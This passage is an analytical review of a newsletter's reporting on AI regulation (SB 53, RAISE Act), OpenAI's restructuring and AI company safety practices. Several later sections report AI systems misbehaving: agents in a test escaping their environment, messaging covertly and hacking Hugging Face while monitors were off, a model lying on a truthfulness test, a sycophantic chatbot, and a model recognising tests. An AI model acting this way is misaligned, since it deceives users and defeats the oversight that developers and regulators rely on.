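All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) or loss of control of a model counts only if someone is hurt or killed. The main incident that counts without such harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring,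 if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation, but it protects only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which apply to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation.

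### Ford's feature and the late amendments

Ford's feature came out in early September, when the bill was close to a final vote. She showed that the industry's complaints had changed with the bill. In 2024 opponents such as Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator had warned that liability would stifle small companies. Now opponents complained of needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and conflicting state laws, mostly in Wiener's office rather than in public. The committee's list of registered opponents supports her point that they mostly complained in private, since it includes trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress but not OpenAI, Meta or Andreessen Horowitz.

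Her account omits a serious objection. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told legislators that the bill should cover models based on their risks, not their developers' size, because a small company could build a dangerous model. They pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek and quoted a passage in Newsom's expert report that cautioned against thresholds based on the developer. They had a point, although legislators had just raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to satisfy the bill's opponents.

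Ford was most critical of another concession, made the week before her article, when legislators removed the bill's requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. That left the bill "more 'trust' than 'verify'", she wrote, because exposing a company that broke its own safety policy would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up. She is right about breaches inside a company, but outsiders can see when a company releases a model without the required report, and they can compare its published reports with its framework.

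The final text strengthened her objection. Ford wrote that the bill would protect contractors and other outside collaborators who spoke up, which may have been true when she wrote it. But according to the committee's analysis of 11 September, recent amendments had removed contractors, leaving outside testers and auditors unprotected. Winshell (2025) covered these changes in December in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, for the San Francisco Public Press. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm.

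Ford also thought the law could matter in court. A negligence case often depends on whether a company took reasonable care, and judges and juries may consider what others in its industry do. If every large lab publishes its safety policy, a plaintiff can show that the defendant did less than its competitors. Ford did not cite a lawyer for this. The law could also help defendants, because if all the labs publish weak policies, a defendant can say that it did what everyone does.

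Transformer's briefing that week, *SB 53 might actually pass*, summarised the feature and repeated its mistaken claim that the bill had already passed the Assembly. Transformer corrected both pieces on 5 September.

Dean Ball, who had left the White House by then, told Ford he was roughly 75% confident that SB 53 would become law by the end of September. Newsom signed it on 29 September. Ball had chosen a date earlier than the governor's deadline, which Ford gave as 15 October. His forecast was more useful than Transformer's two headlines, which would have been true whatever Newsom did, though one correct forecast is weak evidence of skill. Ball had been a prominent critic of SB 1047. He doubted that SB 53 would make the public trust AI companies more, but said that this "doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) notes that he has since joined OpenAI.

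The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) quotes the three leaders of the expert group, who said carefully that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report. The bill had lost its audit requirement before it became law.

### Where the companies stood

Anthropic supported SB 53. It told legislators that it would prefer federal rules, but that AI would keep advancing before Washington acted. It said the bill would make a legal duty of what it and other labs already did, and argued that without such a law, competition might tempt labs to cut back on safety work and disclosure. The law would therefore require little change from Anthropic while binding its rivals, which is a commercial reason to support it but doesn't make the argument wrong. Anthropic did not support every state bill.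 In June its co-founder Jack Clark criticised the RAISE Act, saying that some of its key definitions were too broad or unclear and that it posed a risk to smaller companies.

On 11 August OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Ford called this a "free pass", and quoted the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who suspected that OpenAI just wanted fewer bills. A company that operates everywhere does have reason to want one set of rules, but Ford pointed out that the EU code did not require companies to publish their safety documents in full, so the public would have learned less under Lehane's plan. The final law includes a much narrower version of the idea, under which California may accept compliance with federal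 incident-reporting rules that are at least substantially equivalent to its own.

Ford quoted Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode saying that some of the bill's opponents were "never going to be happy". Encode was one of the bill's three official sponsors, which she should have mentioned. (It was also among the groups that OpenAI had subpoenaed.)

The feature mentions Meta mainly as the founder of a new California super PAC. Ford wrote that this committee and Leading the Future existed to discourage AI regulation "at all costs", but she did not quote either committee or report Meta's view of SB 53. Andreessen Horowitz mainly argued that regulation hurts start-ups and that the states would produce a confusing mix of rules. SB 53 largely spares start-ups by putting most of its duties on companies with over $500 million in revenue. The problem of differing state rules became more serious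 when New York passed a bill with different definitions and deadlines.

### The RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. It was stricter than the version of SB 53 that California enacted three months later.

| Subject | SB 53 as enacted | RAISE Act as passed in June |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue over $500 million | Developers of frontier models that have spent over $100 million on computing for training |
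| Releasing a dangerous model | Not banned | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees who handle critical risks | Employees and contractors |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations |

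Hashim predicted in Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* that the bill would be "the new SB 1047". The Chamber of Progress had called it "an eviction notice" for New York's AI start-ups, but Hashim replied that it applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million on computing. That answers the claim about ordinary start-ups. Clark's worry about smaller companies is harder to dismiss, because the bill would probably have covered Safe Superintelligence, a lab with no revenue that Transformer later used as an example.

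In October, Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* cited state records showing that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000. The group had also spent over $100,000 on digital advertising, including almost $60,000 on Google ads shown more than six million times. This is some of Transformer's best original reporting on the states, because anyone can check the records. Some of the money went towards fighting other New York bills, so the total overstates what the group spent against RAISE.

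Transformer's sources for that article thought a veto unlikely but feared that Governor Hochul would weaken the bill, and they were right. New York governors can propose changes to a bill that has already passed, and in December Issie Lapowsky reported in Transformer that Hochul wanted to replace the bill's whole text with California's, with minimal changes. Lapowsky relied on two people who had read the proposal, and Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) gave the same account from its own sources.

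Lapowsky explained clearly what New York would lose. Large developers already had to obey SB 53 in California, so a copy would add little except a second attorney general who could punish them. She also noticed that companies would have to report incidents only after harm had occurred, whereas RAISE required a report once there was "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk. (This was nearly right, but SB 53's clause on deceptive models does not require harm.)

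Lapowsky's sources clearly preferred the original bill, and one had a "gut reaction" that the industry's super PAC had scared Hochul. Hochul's spokesperson said that campaign donations had no effect on her decisions. Lapowsky also reported that Bores had recently held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for Hochul, so both sides had money involved. She gave less attention to the best argument for Hochul's plan, which is that identical laws would have answered the complaint about conflicting state rules at a time when Trump was using that complaint to justify his executive order.

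Hochul negotiated, although one source described her message as "Take it or leave it". She signed the act on 19 December. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), the agreed version was based on California's law, with a handful of stronger measures that legislators had won back. Ha (2025) reported in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* that she signed the original bill in return for legislators' promise to pass her changes the next year.

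### SB 53 in practice

SB 53's narrow definition of an incident mattered within months of the law taking effect in January 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. California said that this did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Lapowsky had identified this weakness seven months earlier, while Ford's feature had concentrated on audits that would not have begun until 2030. In August, OpenAI called on California to strengthen SB 53 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent checks, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).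 The first two had been part of the bill he vetoed in 2024.

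## OpenAI's restructuring and the safety practices of AI companies

State attorneys general could already oversee OpenAI without an AI law, because a charity controlled it and they can sue a charity that abandons its purpose. To restructure, OpenAI therefore had to satisfy two of them, Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it has its headquarters.

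### The structure OpenAI wanted to leave

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it added a for-profit company, controlled by the nonprofit, to raise money. Investors' profits were capped, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI's charitable purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) reminded the attorneys general that this is not the same as building AGI. Legal experts, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees signed the letter.

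They were objecting to a plan OpenAI had announced in December 2024 to turn the company into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #54*, the nonprofit would have sold its controlling shares and moved into charitable work in fields such as health care and education. It would have had plenty of money but no say over how OpenAI built or released its models.

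OpenAI dropped that plan on 5 May 2025. Its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Evolving OpenAI's Structure* that the nonprofit would keep control and that the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and both attorneys general.

### What "control" meant in May

The journalist Lynette Bye analysed the new plan that week in Transformer's *Who will 'control' OpenAI?*. OpenAI still wanted a PBC with no cap on profits, but it now said the nonprofit would "control" the PBC, without defining the word. Bye assumed it meant a majority of the votes, and cited a Wired report that the nonprofit would be able to appoint and remove the PBC's directors.

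She explained why that might not be enough. Under the old structure, all of the company's commercial work had to serve the nonprofit's mission. If it strayed, the nonprofit's board was supposed to step in, and if the board didn't, the attorneys general could go to court. A PBC's directors have to weigh the mission against profit, no matter who appointed them. They could approve a lucrative but risky product without breaching their duty, so an attorney general would have much less to object to. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given this as the reason the founders did not originally choose a PBC.

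Nathan Calvin of Encode told Transformer that if the nonprofit only appointed directors and the PBC ran things, "that is not really non-profit control in the meaningful sense". Rose Chan Loui, who directs UCLA Law's programme on nonprofits, suggested that control would be more real if the nonprofit had a contractual right to veto decisions or to govern future AGI technology, and if contracts stopped investors from suing when OpenAI did not maximise their profits.

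This was original reporting, and Bye told readers that Encode opposed OpenAI's changes. She quoted nobody who defended the new plan, but she identified the right legal problem. She also saw that the final decision might not be OpenAI's, because Jennings had promised to review the plan and Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, reportedly had the power to block it.

In September, Transformer reported that both attorneys general had threatened to block the restructuring after deaths linked to ChatGPT. It also relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI executives were considering leaving California, along with OpenAI's denial. By then OpenAI was promising the nonprofit $100 billion in shares and a rule that the mission would always guide safety decisions.

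### The October settlement

Both attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead on 28 October. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new PBC, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft got about 27%, and employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%, according to Caixin's *GPT Weekly* (2025). In return, OpenAI accepted 20 conditions. According to Delaware News (2025), Jennings had been trying to ensure that safety would come before the PBC's financial interests, that the nonprofit would keep control, and that it would be treated fairly, both in money and in access to OpenAI's technology.

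| | Old structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the company | Full control | None | Appoints and removes directors |
| Investors' profits | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| Safety decisions | Must serve the mission | Directors balance the mission with profit | Directors consider only the mission, and a nonprofit committee can stop a release |

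The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, in the last row, can demand changes to a model or halt its release. This largely answers Calvin's objection, though only for safety and security, because it gives the nonprofit more power than just choosing directors. Chan Loui had asked for this kind of veto, but she did not get the rest of her list. Microsoft can commercialise OpenAI's technology through 2032 even if OpenAI builds AGI before then, as 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, explains. The directors must also still balance the mission with profit on everything except safety.

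The settlement also had a weakness that Bye did not anticipate. The nonprofit's directors were mostly supervising themselves, because all of them except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the PBC's board.

Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* said the negotiations had won real safeguards, but that "questions remain about how effective they'll be, and how fair the deal is". It described the OpenAI Foundation as now, in theory, the best-funded foundation in the United States. That qualification was right, since the Foundation's $130 billion was in OpenAI shares, not cash. The opening line, that OpenAI was now officially "a for-profit company", was less precise, because OpenAI had had a for-profit arm for six years and a nonprofit still appointed its directors.

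OpenAI justified the restructuring mostly by its need for money. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told members of the OpenAI Forum that the new structure removed the biggest obstacle to progress in AI, which was access to computing power. Taylor said that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Fortune (2025) reported that SoftBank and other investors had made part of their funding conditional on the restructuring, so the need for capital was real. This explains why OpenAI wanted to remove the profit caps, but it doesn't explain why the public should have agreed to their removal.

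Most critics thought the result was worse than the old structure but much better than the December plan. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, called it a relative win on governance but "an enormous loss on the profit caps", which might eventually have brought the nonprofit trillions of dollars. Whitmer, who had fought the first plan, called the settlement "a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, compared it to talking a mugger down to half your money, but he too thought the earlier plan would have been "a complete disaster". Elon Musk's lawyer rejected the deal and promised to keep fighting it in court (Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025)).

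How much the nonprofit lost depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. If OpenAI turns into an ordinary large technology company, the profit caps might never have applied, and a 26% stake is a generous endowment. The caps would have mattered if AGI made OpenAI richer than any company in history. OpenAI says it is working towards that outcome, and Transformer's purpose is to take it seriously, so Transformer was right to leave open in its explainer whether the restructuring was fair.

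### The safety committee in 2026

Musk's case went to trial in 2026, and Kolter's testimony gave the first public evidence of how the committee worked. He said that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for information had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) found this encouraging, but asked when and why the delays had happened.

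The hacking of Hugging Face that July was a harder case, and Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* put it at the top of its news. Roughly 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The company's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, were not running on these tests. In decisions like these, directors may consider only the mission. By September OpenAI had not disclosed whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs, though it said the committee would oversee the investigation.

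Not For Private Gain opposed the restructuring from the start, so it had reason to look for failures, but some of its complaints are easy to check. It found no public sign that the committee, whose members are all part-time, had any staff. OpenAI had not yet appointed a second director to sit only on the nonprofit's board, which the settlement required within a year. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has worked at CAISI, to its board and the safety committee. He will attend the PBC's board meetings without a vote, so his appointment appears to meet the requirement.

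### Subpoenas to critics

While OpenAI was negotiating with the attorneys general, it was sending subpoenas to nonprofits that had criticised it. In October 2025 Transformer reported that more groups had received them than previously known, including the San Francisco Foundation, a 76-year-old charity. OpenAI was looking for links to Musk but did not find any. Transformer credited the story to NBC News but did not mention that a Tarbell fellow had written about the subpoenas there.

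Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the subpoenas "an attempt to bully nonprofit critics", while Kwon defended them. OpenAI, which is in a lawsuit with Musk, may reasonably ask whether he is paying its opponents, but that doesn't explain demands as sweeping as those NBC described. OpenAI's own head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, said that the subpoena to Encode "doesn't seem great". Transformer gave all three positions in two short bullets but quoted only the critical ones.

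Hashim was less careful a month later. In Transformer's *Silicon Valley should put the mask back on*, he cited another subpoena as an example of the industry's declining morals. In it, OpenAI asked a dead teenager's family for details of the eulogies and photographs from his memorial services. Readers could fairly find the request repellent, but Hashim did not give OpenAI's reason for it.

### Model cards and a chatbot that flattered its users

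Much of Transformer's evidence about safety came from documents that companies had published late, or had published and then failed to follow. Hashim had already accused Google of releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a proper model card. In May he reported that Google had "finally" published one for a sister model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google's own tests showed that Flash did worse than its predecessor on text and image safety. Hashim was only repeating Google's results, but they support his earlier complaint better than his argument about broken promises did, because a delay in publishing a model card can keep users from learning that a model is less safe than its predecessor. SB 53's disclosure requirements would not necessarily reveal such a decline, because they cover catastrophic risks, not every drop in a safety score.

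The same edition summarised OpenAI's second account of the GPT-4o update that had flattered users. Testers had noticed that something about the model was "off", but OpenAI released it anyway. The company admitted that this was a mistake and promised to do better. Hashim had condemned the rollout a week earlier, without this evidence. The admission strengthened his case considerably, because it showed that OpenAI had overruled its own testers' doubts rather than simply missed the problem.

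In October Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would regain some of GPT-4o's personality, now that OpenAI had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues". When GPT-5.1 followed in November, Hashim wrote that it was "clearly designed to bring back" some of the old sycophancy, and that OpenAI seemed to be chasing engagement. He cited a report that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told investors that engagement fell after the company removed those traits. This is decent evidence of a motive, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.1 flattered people as the April update had, and Hashim cited no test of whether it did. He also quoted a better question from Miles Brundage, who wondered why OpenAI had released the model with "various known safety regressions" from the previous month's version.

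### xAI and the limits of testing

Transformer's clearest example of a company breaking its own rules took up two lines in *OpenAI's descent into slop*, the edition of 3 October. xAI's safety framework said that its models should lie no more than 50% of the time on a test of truthfulness. Its new coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, lied 71.9% of the time, and xAI released it anyway. Readers did not need to share Hashim's views on AI to see the problem, because xAI had chosen both the test and the limit. The item appeared among the week's company news, without a reply from xAI. It deserved more space in an edition that also covered the signing of SB 53, which makes such policies binding on large developers. (Hashim also repeated there Ford's outdated claim that the law protects contractors.)

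Coverage of Grok, xAI's chatbot, also relied on other people's findings. In September Transformer reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren had questioned xAI's $200 million defence contract, citing Grok's antisemitic posts. The weekly edition of 9 January 2026, by Hashim and Ford, carried the headline *Why hasn't anyone stopped Grok?* (Transformer). In March teenagers in Tennessee sued xAI, alleging that Grok had generated sexual images of them as minors, according to Reuters and AP headlines collected in Distill Intelligence's *AI Leaders Weekly Briefing*.

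Ford reported in the autumn that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise when someone was testing it. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, a good score in its model card is weak evidence of how it will behave for users, and even a company that publishes everything on time may not know how its models behave outside a test. Outside testers face the same difficulty, though they are not assessing their own product. On 18 December Hashim covered the first Frontier AI Trends Report from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute found that AI was making dangerous laboratory work accessible to novices and that models were getting better at replicating themselves. Both findings concern the abilities of models rather than the conduct of any particular company.

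OpenAI's written safety commitments looked weaker in 2026. Its Preparedness Framework had not been updated since April 2025 when Not For Private Gain reviewed it in September, although OpenAI had promised to consider updating it at least once a year. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower document to comply with SB 53 and the EU's rules. The new document says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input, for example, while the older framework provides for outside testing. California can penalise OpenAI for violating the narrower document. In August, after the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI said it would update the Preparedness Framework and slow its training in the meantime.

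### OpenAI compared with Anthropic

Hashim's opening column on 3 October was more about OpenAI's priorities than its safety practices. OpenAI had just launched a shopping feature in ChatGPT and Sora, an app with a feed of AI-generated videos. He thought these products were a distraction, and that OpenAI would find it hard not to favour them if they made more money than better models did. He included Altman's defence that such products help pay for the work on AGI. Anthropic, by contrast, had released what seemed to be the world's best coding model, and Hashim suspected that the company's "single-minded focus" would serve it better in the race to AGI.

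He added that people might come to wish Anthropic had been distracted by a video feed too. For someone worried about transformative AI, a company that wastes effort on videos is arguably less dangerous than one that concentrates on automating AI research, so the column gives no reason to think Anthropic was the safer of the two.

Transformer's own reporting on SB 53 gave firmer evidence that the companies differed. After Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, Transformer asked every other frontier developer whether it would do the same, and none did. The test was simple and fair, but it measured the companies' politics rather than the safety of their models.

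Hashim was gentler with Anthropic when its product caused harm. In November Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack companies and governments. The AI did 80–90% of the work, and four intrusions succeeded before Anthropic stopped the campaign. Hashim relayed the company's account and treated it as a warning about what AI could now do. He did not ask why Anthropic's safeguards had not stopped the hackers sooner, although his column at the top of the same edition attacked OpenAI over GPT-5.1. Anthropic deserved credit for disclosing the attacks, but OpenAI had also published the account of GPT-4o that Transformer used to criticise it.

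OpenAI closed Sora in March 2026, according to *The 'AI slop' backlash kills Sora* (2026). The closure fits Hashim's view that the app was a distraction, but it counts against his worry that OpenAI would be unable to resist putting such products first.
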